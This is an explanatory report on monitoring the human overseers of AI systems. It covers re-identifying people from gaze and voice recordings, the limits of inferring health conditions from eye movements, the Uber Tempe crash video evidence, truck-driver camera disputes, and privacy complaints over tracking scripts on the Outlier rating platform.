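The similarity between two recordings is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the software treats the recordings as coming from one person. It accepts more impostors if the threshold is low and rejects more genuine matches if it is high. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent, and it is 50% for random guessing.

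Lohr and Komogortsev tested the network on another 59 people, who read a text while an EyeLink 1000 recorded one eye 1,000 times a second. With five seconds of reading from each of two recordings half an hour apart, the equal error rate was 3.66%. The software correctly picked the reader out of the whole group in 53 of 58 cases. Using twenty seconds from each recording cut the equal error rate to 0.38%, and longer samples did not improve it further.

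Participants came back for further rounds over 37 months. Matching five seconds of reading from these later rounds to their first recordings gave error rates between 6.1% and 8.9%. The error roughly doubled by the second round but did not rise steadily after that, although only 13 people remained in the comparison by the end. A signature computed today could therefore still help someone match a recording made three years from now.

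The method also works when people aren't all reading the same text. Its error rate was 3.4% and 5.5% for two video-watching tasks, and 5.5% for a ball-popping game that was not in the training data. More relevant to raters, *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) describes earlier work that distinguished people while they read, wrote, browsed the web and watched videos at a desktop screen. *Assentication* (2017), which compares ways of continuously checking who is at a computer, is more cautious about gaze because some ordinary activities interrupt the tracking and a person's gaze patterns may change.

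Most webcams would give the software far less data. When Lohr and Komogortsev reduced their recordings to about 31 samples a second and retrained the network, the error rate rose to 23% with five seconds of reading, but was about 5% with a full minute. A real webcam would probably do worse, because the reduced data still had the precision of a laboratory tracker, but an employer would also have far more than a minute of recording per rater.

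### Why the lowest error rates depend on calibration

A much larger study, *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024), reported far lower error rates. It used gaze recordings of 9,202 people that Meta provided. The virtual-reality headset tracked both eyes 72 times a second, about as well as a Meta Quest Pro. The researchers trained their network on 6,747 people and tested it on the other 2,455. The best version reached an equal error rate of 0.04% using 20 seconds of each person's gaze as they followed a jumping dot.

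Much of that result comes from calibration. The optical axis of the eye runs through the centers of the eyeball and the pupil. The visual axis, or line of sight, runs from the object to the spot of sharpest vision on the retina. The angle between them differs from person to person, and calibration estimates it. Because the network received both axes, it could in effect recover each person's calibration settings. Everyone had calibrated only once, in a session of about 20 minutes, so these settings were identical in the two recordings compared. The network still achieved 0.27% when given only the difference between the axes, and 3.73% when given only the calibrated line of sight.

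*Gaze Authentication* (Lohr, Proulx and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 8,849 people from the same dataset and added a second calibration, with dots 75 cm away instead of two meters. The model that did best when the settings stayed the same had an error rate of 0.01%, which rose to 36.6% when the settings changed. Training on both calibrations, with newer gaze-estimation software, reduced the error rate to about 6%, which was no better than using gaze without any calibration.

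About 6% from 20 seconds is a more realistic figure for a headset than 0.04%, and even the 6% comes from recordings made within a single session. A company that stores calibration settings alongside its clips may still reveal an extra clue, especially if it reuses the same settings for weeks.

Poor tracking doesn't necessarily make people harder to recognize. In the 2024 study, Lohr and colleagues grouped people by how accurately the headset had tracked them. When the network received only the calibrated line of sight, the error rate was about 9% for the best-tracked people and 2.6% or 4.1% for the worst-tracked, depending on the training data. The pattern did not hold when the network received both axes. One possible explanation is that a tracker's mistakes are distinctive, since a drooping eyelid may distort the estimates in much the same way every time.

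### Picking one person out of a workforce

An equal error rate describes a comparison between two recordings. Identifying the person in an unlabeled clip takes many such comparisons, and each could produce a false match. If someone had an unlabeled gaze clip from an operation like Uber's, with 254 operators, and a named recording of each operator, a 6% error rate would mean that the right operator matched 94% of the time and that about 15 of the other 253 matched falsely. In a workforce of 5,000, there would be about 300 false matches.

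That produces a shortlist, which a date or a route might narrow to one name. Some people are also much easier to recognize than the average suggests. Lohr and colleagues set a threshold that only one in 50,000 comparisons between different people would pass. With uncalibrated gaze, about 12% of comparisons between recordings of the same person passed it.

Identifying someone by gaze gets harder as the group grows. In 2024 Lohr and colleagues estimated that it would be no better than chance in a group of about 148,000 people. The estimate is very rough because they extended a curve fitted to groups of at most 5,000. Gaze would be a poor way to find someone in a city, but it would work better among a company's overseers, who form a much smaller group.

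Matching people across different devices is harder still. Aziz and Komogortsev took EyeLink recordings of 21 people reading and tried to match them with recordings from two other trackers. For a tracker in a virtual-reality headset, used about 23 months apart from the EyeLink, the error rate was 35% with up to a minute of reading. The software identified the right person 15% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. For a pair of tracking glasses, the error rate was 45% and the software never identified the right person, even though the glasses and the EyeLink had recorded at the same time. The signatures clustered more by device than by person.

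This method would not reliably match a driver's gaze data from a gaming headset at home to the same driver in a fleet's recordings. But the sample was only 21 people, the trackers did not all record the same eye, and the network was trained only on EyeLink data. Training it on data from several devices might improve the results. Within one fleet, differences between devices are not a problem if all the drivers wear the same model of glasses.

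| Study | People tested | Device | Recordings compared | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr and Komogortsev | 58 | EyeLink 1000 | 5 s of reading, 30 minutes apart | 3.7% |
| Lohr and Komogortsev | 13 to 58 | EyeLink 1000 | 5 s of reading, later rounds up to 37 months | 6.1 to 8.9% |
| Lohr and colleagues, 2024 | 2,455 | VR headset | 20 s, same session, same calibration | 0.04% |
| Lohr and colleagues, 2025 | 1,983 | VR headset | 20 s, same session, no calibration | 5.8% |
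| Lohr and colleagues, 2025 | 1,983 | VR headset | 20 s, same session, different calibration | 36.6% for the model that did best with one |
| Aziz and Komogortsev | 21 | EyeLink and VR headset | Up to 60 s of reading, about 23 months apart | 35% |
| Aziz and Komogortsev | 21 | EyeLink and glasses | 60 s of reading, at the same time | 45% |

### Faces and irises in eye video

Unlike gaze data, eye video shows the eye itself, and a cabin camera usually shows the whole face, which any colleague could recognize without software.

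The texture of the iris is far more stable than eye movements. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) followed children over intervals of up to eight and a half years. Two iris-matching programs failed to match a child's eye with its earlier image in 0.20% and 0.33% of comparisons on average. These rates are much lower than the 6 to 9% equal error rates for eye movements, though the two measures are not directly comparable because the iris figures count only missed matches. The researchers also controlled the quality of the iris images.

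An eye tracker's images may not be detailed enough to identify the wearer by their iris. Lohr and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that manufacturers tune some trackers for accuracy and low power consumption, which reduces iris detail, and that others use sensors that produce no image. The Neon glasses record each eye at 192 by 192 pixels, and the iris fills only part of that picture. A sharper camera could capture enough detail to identify the wearer, or to let a thief try to fool an iris scanner. The wearer could not replace their iris as they would a stolen password.

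Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested whether software could identify people from images of their eyes or from their gaze direction alone. They took 100 images from each of 36 people, trained the software on 75 of each person's images and tested it on the other 25. It named the right person for 97.7% of the eye images. It was right 72.6% of the time when given only the estimated gaze direction, which is three numbers per image, and 38.1% of the time when gaze was rounded to coarse directions. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

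The software may have been recognizing something other than eyes. It scored 95.5% using just six numbers that described where the eye sat in the image and how bright the image was. All the images of a person came from one continuous sequence, so the position of the headset and the lighting could have identified them. When the researchers subtracted the linear effects of those six numbers from the images, the score barely fell, so the images contained other clues as well. These results don't show how well the software would recognize the same people the next day. But clues from a single session could still help identify drivers in a fleet. If a driver's seat position and the morning light link a hundred clips from one shift, a name attached to one clip identifies the driver in all of them.

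### What a voice adds

Speaker recognition similarly uses a network to turn a stretch of speech into a signature. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, tested voice, gaze, typing and walking. On VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from 1,251 people, the better of two voice networks had an equal error rate of 0.90%. The network from *Eye Know You Too* had error rates of 6.7% to 8.8% on three gaze datasets. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, and engine noise or short exclamations would make a driver's voice harder to recognize. Still, voice is probably a stronger identifier than gaze, and it stays in the clips if a company removes only the names.

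Khan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to guess a person's gender from the signatures. The guesses were right 86% and 95% of the time for the two voice networks, and 57% to 78% of the time for gaze, where chance was 50%. Once trained, such a classifier also works on people who were not in its training data. The signatures contained this information even though the developers had trained the networks only to tell people apart. A company that deletes the recordings and keeps only the signatures therefore still has other information about the person, although an employer usually knows a worker's gender already.

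Voice recordings can also reveal some health information. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and more monotonous, and most people can hear when a colleague has a cold or has been drinking. Using software to detect subtler signs in speech would raise the same statistical problems as using it to detect them in gaze.

What people say is usually more revealing than how their voice sounds. A driver who phones a clinic during a break discloses a health problem outright, and a microphone in a rater's home may pick up a partner or child who never agreed to be recorded. Transcripts make such remarks easy to search for. If the company saves audio only around interventions, it will not keep most private conversations, but it will still keep any that an intervention interrupts.

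### Health and other traits in gaze

Muscles, nerves and several areas of the brain control eye movements, so anything that affects them can change how the eyes move. Tiredness changes how often and how long people blink, how far their eyelids open and how fast their eyes move. Alcohol makes saccades slower and less accurate, and makes it harder to follow a moving object smoothly. Researchers have also found unusual eye movements in people with Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, autism, schizophrenia and depression.

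Gaze also varies with skill and personality. Experts and novices look at things differently in fields such as chess and surgery, and some studies have estimated personality traits from gaze during everyday tasks. Employers might be more tempted by an estimate of skill than by a medical one, because they could use it to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

What a recording can reveal depends partly on what the person was looking at. To study addiction, for example, researchers may show pictures of drugs next to neutral pictures and measure which ones hold a person's attention. A safety driver will rarely see anything like that. Grading images is much closer to such an experiment, because a rater may see thousands of pictures in a month, some of them violent or sexual, and the employer would know exactly when each one was on the screen.

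Raters of text spend much of the day reading, another standard task in eye-tracking research. People with dyslexia often move their eyes differently when they read, and so do people reading in a second language. Gaze recordings can also show which words a reader finds difficult. A company studying why a rater rejected an answer would need to examine the same pauses and rereadings that can reveal these things.

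Drivers constantly follow moving cars and pedestrians with their eyes, which is part of what a clinical test requires. But a clinician controls the target's speed and path and gives every patient the same target. Drivers on different streets follow different targets, so differences in their eye movements may come from the streets rather than the drivers. Software is also poor at detecting these following movements in recordings of everyday activity, as Kothari and colleagues found.

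A difference between groups is also a long way from a test for one person. Suppose that some measure, such as saccade speed, has the same bell-shaped spread in people with and without a condition, but that the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. With the cutoff halfway between the averages,

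sensitivity = specificity = Φ(d/2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of half a standard deviation medium. It yields a sensitivity and specificity of only 60%, when a coin toss would give 50%. Reaching 80% takes a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. A large enough study can therefore prove that a condition affects eye movements without providing a useful way to detect it in a particular driver.

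### What a positive result means

Even 80% accuracy is less useful than it sounds if the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of a company's 5,000 overseers have a condition, and software looks for it with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 990 | 1,030 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 3,960 | 3,970 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

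The software flags 1,030 people, of whom 40 (3.9%) have the condition. It wrongly flags about 25 people for every one it flags correctly. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to 99.2% for half of the flagged people to have the condition.

Testing the flagged people again would help if the second result were independent of the first. A second test would then leave 230 people flagged, of whom 32 (14%) had the condition. But repeated gaze tests on the same person are rarely independent. If a drooping eyelid made the tracker mismeasure someone's eye movements on Monday, it will probably do the same on Tuesday.

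A larger share of flags are correct when the condition is common. If 1,000 of the 5,000 overseers are drowsy at the end of a night shift, the same accuracy produces 800 correct flags and 800 false ones. A false alarm about drowsiness may lead to no more than an unnecessary break for a driver, but a driver suspected of having Parkinson's disease can lose their job.

The 40 people the software correctly flags lose control over who knows about their condition. Some may have decided not to tell their employer, and others may not know about it themselves. The 990 people it wrongly flags could face medical examinations or lose shifts because of an illness they don't have. They can't dispute the result if the company keeps it to itself. The software also misses ten people who have the condition, and a company that trusts it may assume they are healthy.

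More accurate software, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, would wrongly flag about 50 people instead of 990, but it would also do harm by exposing nearly all of the 50 people who actually have the condition.

Companies may use the results even if their accuracy is low. In the example, someone the software flags is about 15 times as likely to have the condition as someone it doesn't flag. An insurer could therefore reduce its average costs by turning away everyone the software flags, even though almost none of them have the condition.

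### From the laboratory to the shift

Most of this research uses set tasks, good trackers and selected participants. Health studies often compare patients who already have a diagnosis with healthy volunteers. A workforce includes people with early or mild symptoms, who are harder to detect, and people whose eye movements are unusual for other reasons, such as medication or a night without sleep. If these differences lowered sensitivity to 60% and specificity to 70%, the software in the example would flag 1,515 people, of whom 30 would have the condition.

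Equipment and recording conditions can also produce false symptoms. Webcam data can make readers appear to skip words they have read, so an employer searching these recordings for reading difficulties could mistake camera errors for signs of dyslexia. In a car, an unusual pupil size may have more to do with the weather than with the driver's health.

Recognition should lose less accuracy in the workplace, at least for people who use the same device every day. The half-minute clips that a company might save around interventions are longer than the 20 seconds used in the virtual-reality studies. A driver who intervenes once every two hours would produce about 1,000 such clips a year. If the company replaced the driver's name with a code, every clip would carry the same code, making the clips even easier to link. One remark that revealed the driver's name could then identify the driver in all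 of them.

Some employers may want to recognize workers from their recordings. A company that hires raters remotely could use gaze or voice to check that the person who passed the entrance test is the one doing the work. That would be a secondary use if the company had collected the recordings to train a system, and it would give the company a reason to keep gaze or voice signatures it might otherwise have deleted.

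An employer's largest advantage over a laboratory is that it can record each person for much longer. A full-time safety driver works about 2,000 hours a year, while each participant in the virtual-reality studies provided about 20 minutes. More hours average out random errors, but not persistent errors caused by a driver's glasses or seat height. They also let the company compare drivers with their own past recordings instead of with a group of patients. A slowing of a driver's saccades over two years could be a stronger warning than one unusual result, because the comparison removes ordinary differences between people. A change of route or an update to the tracker's software could also explain the slowing, and the company would have to rule these out before drawing any conclusion about the driver's health.

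## What happened when drivers were filmed at work?

The best-documented case of a filmed safety driver is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Video from inside the car showed that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road, and prosecutors used it against her. The case also reflected badly on her employer, Uber, which had cameras in its test cars but hardly ever watched the recordings. Truck and delivery drivers have worked with similar cameras for longer and in far greater numbers. Most dislike being filmed, although the footage has cleared some of them of blame.

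### What the camera showed in Tempe

The NTSB timed Vasquez's glances over the 39 minutes she spent on public roads that night. She was looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, one loop earlier. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven times for at least three seconds.

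Uber's system detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up about five seconds later, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

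Vasquez told investigators she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone had been streaming a television program from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash.

The camera could not show what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was outside its view. Investigators found a slot there that could hold a phone, but they had no image of a phone in it. The 34% therefore measures only where her eyes pointed, but Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts*, an essay on test drivers, credits the NTSB with finding that she spent 34% of her time looking at a phone that was streaming the show. The NTSB did conclude that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, but it did so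 by combining the video with the phone records.

### How Uber had used its recordings

Uber banned its operators from using phones while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them on video breaking the rule, retrained nine and fired nine. It recorded a check only if it found a violation, so it could not tell the NTSB how many checks it had made. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched video of Vasquez before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

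Managers neglected the video partly because they did not want operators to think "we were just spying on them", a supervisor explained in Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). But the cameras ran anyway, so the operators were still exposed to anyone who later obtained the video. They also lost the benefit of a manager noticing a dangerous habit early.

Regular checks would have been practical. If the 16 supervisors in Tempe had split the work of watching ten minutes of video per week for each of the 254 operators, each supervisor would have spent about two hours and 40 minutes a week on it. Ten minutes from almost any part of Vasquez's last drive would probably have revealed the problem, though it is unknown whether she drove like that on earlier shifts.

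Operators may also need the video to understand their own behavior. Adam Caplinger, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. Managers then showed him footage in which he kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he told Wired. Uber fired him, so he could not apply what he had learned, and his colleagues had a reason not to report themselves.

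Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to a single operator. Caplinger and another operator whom Uber fired for taking a photo both said they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. The NTSB likewise described the second person as both a reminder of the operator's duties and another pair of eyes.

The board also linked Vasquez's behavior to automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

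### How the video became evidence against the driver

Police took the memory card from the car's camera before dawn. They soon published footage of the last seconds before the crash on Twitter, showing both Vasquez's face and Herzberg, even though the county attorney had warned them this could jeopardize a fair trial. According to Wired, Arizona's governor called the footage disturbing when he suspended Uber's tests in the state. Vasquez said she later overheard someone in a restaurant line ask whether she was the person who had killed "that lady".

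The police also wrote that she appeared to "react and show a smirk or laugh" while looking down (Sperling, 2018). That would fit someone watching a show, but also someone listening to one or reading a joke from a colleague.

In March 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty.

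In *Demand For Dismissal*, the driver's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), wrote that a detective had told the grand jury he counted at least 166 looks toward her right knee. Wired gives the average length of her downward glances as 2.56 seconds. Together, these figures give about seven minutes, whereas the NTSB's 34% comes to nearly eleven. The counts may cover different parts of the drive, or the police and the NTSB may have used different rules for what counted as looking down. A jury would need to know these choices because they affect any count of glances taken from video.

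The lawyers mainly disputed which phone she had been looking at. Vasquez had two, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a gold one. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison argued that the phone near her knee was the work phone, which did not have the Hulu app. They said that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that she looked down to read work messages, which Uber required her to follow in real time.

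| | Vasquez's interview in 2018 | Police and prosecutors | Defense lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse | Near her right knee, playing the show | On the passenger seat, playing sound through the car |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat | – | Near her right knee |
| Reason for looking down | Using Uber's tablet | Watching the show | Reading work messages |

The video gave the defense some support. A detective had noted that the phone Vasquez took out at the start of the shift had a black case. According to the lawyers, the footage after the crash shows her picking up the gold phone from what appears to be the passenger seat. But their account conflicts with what she told the NTSB a month after the crash, when she said both phones had been elsewhere and did not mention reading messages. If the lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but for a reason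 that would shift much of the blame to Uber.

No court settled the question. Prosecutors replied that Vasquez could present her "alternative account" at trial, and a judge refused to send the case back to the grand jury, as ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, by Billeaud and Snow, reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer blamed Uber for leaving her alone in the car.

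A more intrusive recording might have helped her. The footage from Uber's camera made her look guilty but wasn't detailed enough to test her explanation. Tracking glasses with a scene camera would probably have shown which phone was near her knee and what was on its screen. That could have refuted the main accusation or confirmed it beyond much doubt.

A critique on the Visual Expert website makes a different complaint, that the police ignored evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers. This matters because Arizona's test for criminal negligence compares a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same situation, which her lawyers argued meant another person monitoring an automated car. Video of one driver isn't enough for that comparison, but Uber had the cameras to film many operators on uneventful shifts.

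### Monitoring since the crash

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car and a new inward-facing camera system made by Nauto. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber described the system to the NTSB as a coaching tool. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

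Unlike a review the next day, a chime can interrupt a dangerous glance, but it sounds only after the glance reaches a set time limit. Only seven of Vasquez's last 23 downward glances lasted three seconds or more, so a chime set at three seconds would have missed the other 16. A shorter limit would catch more of them but could also make the chime go off when a driver is watching a cyclist in the mirror.

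According to the Rockefeller Foundation essay, the industry's test cars normally carry cameras, sensors and audio recorders to monitor their drivers. Private cars such as Teslas also have automatic attention checks, but owners who ignore the warnings risk losing a feature rather than their jobs.

### What truck and delivery drivers object to

Truckers protested against inward-facing cameras well before the Tempe crash. When the trucking company Swift introduced them in 2015, its president told staff in a video that the cameras were meant to look after drivers, not to spy on them. Fortune (2015) reported that drivers complained on industry forums about excessive oversight and invasion of privacy.

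The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's nonprofit research organization, published a survey on driver-facing cameras in 2023. It covered 2,100 drivers, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. About 650 of them worked with such cameras and gave them an average approval score of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10, FleetOwner reported. Heavy Duty Trucking gives the score as 2.6, but CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* quotes ATRI's figure as 2.24.

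These drivers already had cameras in their cabs, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the low score, though ATRI partly blamed limited experience, confusion about the different systems and unclear company policies. Privacy was another major reason. Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and several reported voyeurism, unwanted comments about their appearance and sexual harassment. A policy against using video for discipline would not address those complaints, because the harm comes from the people watching the video.

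Drivers also feared that in a lawsuit, given enough footage, the other side's lawyers would find some minor lapse to blame them for. The Tempe case gives some support to this fear, because prosecutors had footage of Vasquez's whole drive, not just the last few seconds.

Drivers with a union can negotiate over the cameras. The Teamsters, who represent UPS drivers, won a ban on inward-facing video recording in their 2023 contract with the company. Such a ban is much simpler to enforce than a promise about how managers will use the video. It would also prevent a company from filming drivers' eyes to train an automated system, even if managers never saw the results.

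Amazon's delivery drivers mostly work for contractors and have had less bargaining power. In 2021 Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in its contractors' vans. One lens faces the driver, and software flags events such as distraction. Drivers who refused to consent to biometric data collection could lose their jobs. Later that year, drivers told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the system had flagged them when other cars cut them off or when they looked at a side mirror, and that these events could cost them bonuses.

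The complaint about mirrors is especially relevant to safety drivers. If the glance that would explain an intervention also lowers a driver's score, the driver has a reason not to look, which would make the driving less safe and the gaze data less useful.

### Do the cameras make driving safer?

Employers have a serious argument for filming drivers, because a distracted truck driver can kill people who never agreed to that risk. Heavy Duty Trucking cites an estimate that in-cab cameras combined with corrective training could prevent 801 deaths and 25,007 injury crashes a year involving trucks and buses. The estimate assumes that the whole industry adopts both measures and that other fleets improve as much as those already studied.

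Drivers report some benefits from the cameras. Together for Safer Roads, a coalition that promotes road safety, surveyed more than 500 professional drivers. According to Automotive Fleet, 53% said they had become more careful after getting a camera, over a quarter remembered avoiding a crash because of an alert, and more than one in five said that footage had cleared them. These answers are a poor measure of how many crashes the cameras prevented, because a driver who brakes after an alert cannot know whether there would have been a crash without it.

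Amazon reported that accidents fell 48% during a trial of its cameras from April to October 2020, which covered about two million miles of delivery routes. Amazon paid for the trial, had an interest in the result and gave no figures for a comparison group. The pandemic had also changed traffic during those months, so the cameras may not have caused the whole fall.

A 2017 study by Bell and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government agency, suggests that supervision is the important factor. They followed 315 vehicles from trucking and oil-and-gas service companies. Some drivers saw a warning light after a harsh maneuver, others saw the light and received coaching from supervisors who used video, and a control group received neither. Only the coached group reduced its risky driving significantly more than the control group did. The study measured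 risky maneuvers, which are far more common than crashes and so easier to count, but its result is consistent with what happened at Uber, where cameras without regular supervision did little to keep operators off their phones.

ATRI is trying to measure the cameras' effect on safety across the industry. Its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects figures from trucking companies for one year before they installed the cameras and one year after. A separate survey covers companies that have not installed them, which should help separate the cameras' effect from general trends in crashes. But companies choose whether to install cameras, and one that does may also hire better trainers or replace its oldest trucks in the same year. ATRI collected responses until late July 2026, and its publication list showed no results by September.

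### When footage clears a driver

Trucking companies often tell drivers that a camera will protect them from false accusations. ATRI asked lawyers and insurance specialists how often footage does this. They estimated that driver-facing footage clears the driver in 49% of lawsuits and 52% of insurance claims, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*. These figures don't come from a count of cases, and many of the lawyers defend trucking companies.

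The same lawyers gave a higher figure for road-facing cameras, estimating that the footage helps clear the driver 63% of the time and supports a finding of negligence 36% of the time, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. A road-facing camera can show that another car swerved into the truck's lane without filming the driver. The promise that footage will protect drivers is therefore a better argument for filming the road than for filming them, though only an inward-facing camera can disprove a claim that the driver was on the phone.

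The lawyers said driver-facing footage can both help and hurt a trucking company. Someone who sues the company can demand the recordings and may find a longer history of lapses to present as negligence. If the company had months of video of a driver using a phone and did nothing, the recordings are also evidence of its own failure to supervise, much as they were for Uber.

### What makes drivers more willing to accept cameras

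ATRI's *Highlighted Research* reports that approval was 87% higher when companies used video for proactive safety work, such as coaching drivers before anything went wrong. An 87% increase from the average of 2.24 would bring approval only to 4.2, still below the middle of the scale. The survey also cannot show that coaching caused the difference, since companies that coach their drivers may treat them better in other ways.

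Drivers and experts agreed that safety managers should be the main people with access to the footage, according to Truck News' *Truckers not fans of driver-facing cameras due to privacy concerns*. Fewer people could then misuse it, but a driver harassed by a safety manager would need another protection, such as a log of who watched each clip.

The insurance and legal experts also preferred cameras that save video only around an event, such as hard braking, to cameras that record continuously. Most of a driver's day is then never saved, which leaves opposing lawyers less video to search. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* (2026) describes growing acceptance among drivers since ATRI's survey, but calls the evidence anecdotal. Drivers may be accepting cameras partly because fewer employers operate without them.

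If the camera in the Tempe crash had used event-only recording and saved just the 20 seconds before impact, investigators would still have seen Vasquez look down for five seconds and look up too late. They would not have had the 26.5-second look from the previous loop or the 34% figure. This would have left less evidence of a habit for prosecutors and for anyone trying to show that Uber could have noticed it.

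## What happened when AI raters and data workers were monitored?

Raters already work under close electronic monitoring, mostly of their screens, keyboards and faces. In October 2026, this monitoring led to formal complaints against Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data to AI developers, over its treatment of freelancers on its Outlier platform. Scale AI denies the allegations. Raters are in a weaker position than the UPS drivers who negotiated a ban on inward-facing video, because many have no union and a platform can cut off their work without explanation.

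### The complaints against Outlier

Outlier's freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes in fields such as coding and physics. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, reports that there are more than 900,000 of them and announces five complaints to data protection authorities. The group filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands on October 27. Scale AI's customers include OpenAI, Google and Meta, which also owns 49% of the company.

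Each complaint concerns one worker. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, the workers complained in the four countries where they live because Scale AI has no European headquarters. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with one lead regulator. Without a lead regulator, the national authorities could reach different conclusions about the same practices.

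noyb alleges that trackers from other companies ran in workers' browsers while they did their tasks. A tracker is a piece of code in a web page that sends information about the visitor elsewhere. The alleged recipients include TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and the information includes internet addresses, identifiers and details of the page, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb.

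Workers also had to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, an identity verification company. noyb calls these checks invasive and objects that workers had to repeat them without explanation (Bot Mutiny, *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI*, 2026, citing Reuters' report on the filings).

noyb also says that Outlier never replied to four workers who requested their personal data, the first in December 2025 and the last in May 2026. This should be the easiest allegation to check, since a regulator needs little more than the dated messages. It also bears on the others, because workers who can't see their own files have trouble finding out what the company recorded or whether it affected their access to tasks.

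### How researchers found the trackers

DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis for labor disputes, published the investigation behind the complaints on October 15. They interviewed 35 workers and identified 16 programs that Outlier used to track them, according to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article by the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia. Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026) reports that the technical sample was browser traffic from 11 workers and that the researchers also analyzed 94 manuals for raters, but these details deserve more caution because ChatGPT wrote the summary.

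A browser can record every request a page makes to other computers. If a worker turns on this recording during a task, researchers can look up who owns each destination and sometimes read what the browser sent. In the Dutch case, a capture from May 22, 2026, showed connections to trackers associated with Fullstory, Sprig, LinkedIn, Google and others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

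Fullstory is the most revealing of these because it offers session replay. Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan explain in *No boundaries* that session-replay scripts record keystrokes, mouse movements, scrolling and the entire contents of the pages a person visits. The script stores the page, then logs each change and when it happened. Other software can rebuild the page and repeat the changes in order, so a viewer can watch the worker move the cursor and enter text without using a camera.

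In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input, and made network requests every few seconds. Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Such a video could show a sentence that a rater typed and then deleted, or how long they hesitated before choosing an answer.

noyb's filings mention as many as 19 trackers, while Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, a page of measurements by a company that makes tracker-blocking software, lists 35. Ghostery found Fullstory on 62% of the site's pages, Facebook on 61% and TikTok on 58%. Its list also includes services that supply fonts or store files, and its figures don't separate recruitment pages from the pages where people work. The figures are evidence that these trackers ran on the site, but the workers' own captures are better evidence that they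 ran during paid tasks.

A good capture can show that a worker's browser contacted Facebook, but not what Facebook did with the data or whether the worker had clicked "accept" on a cookie notice. Regulators would need Scale AI's records to settle that.

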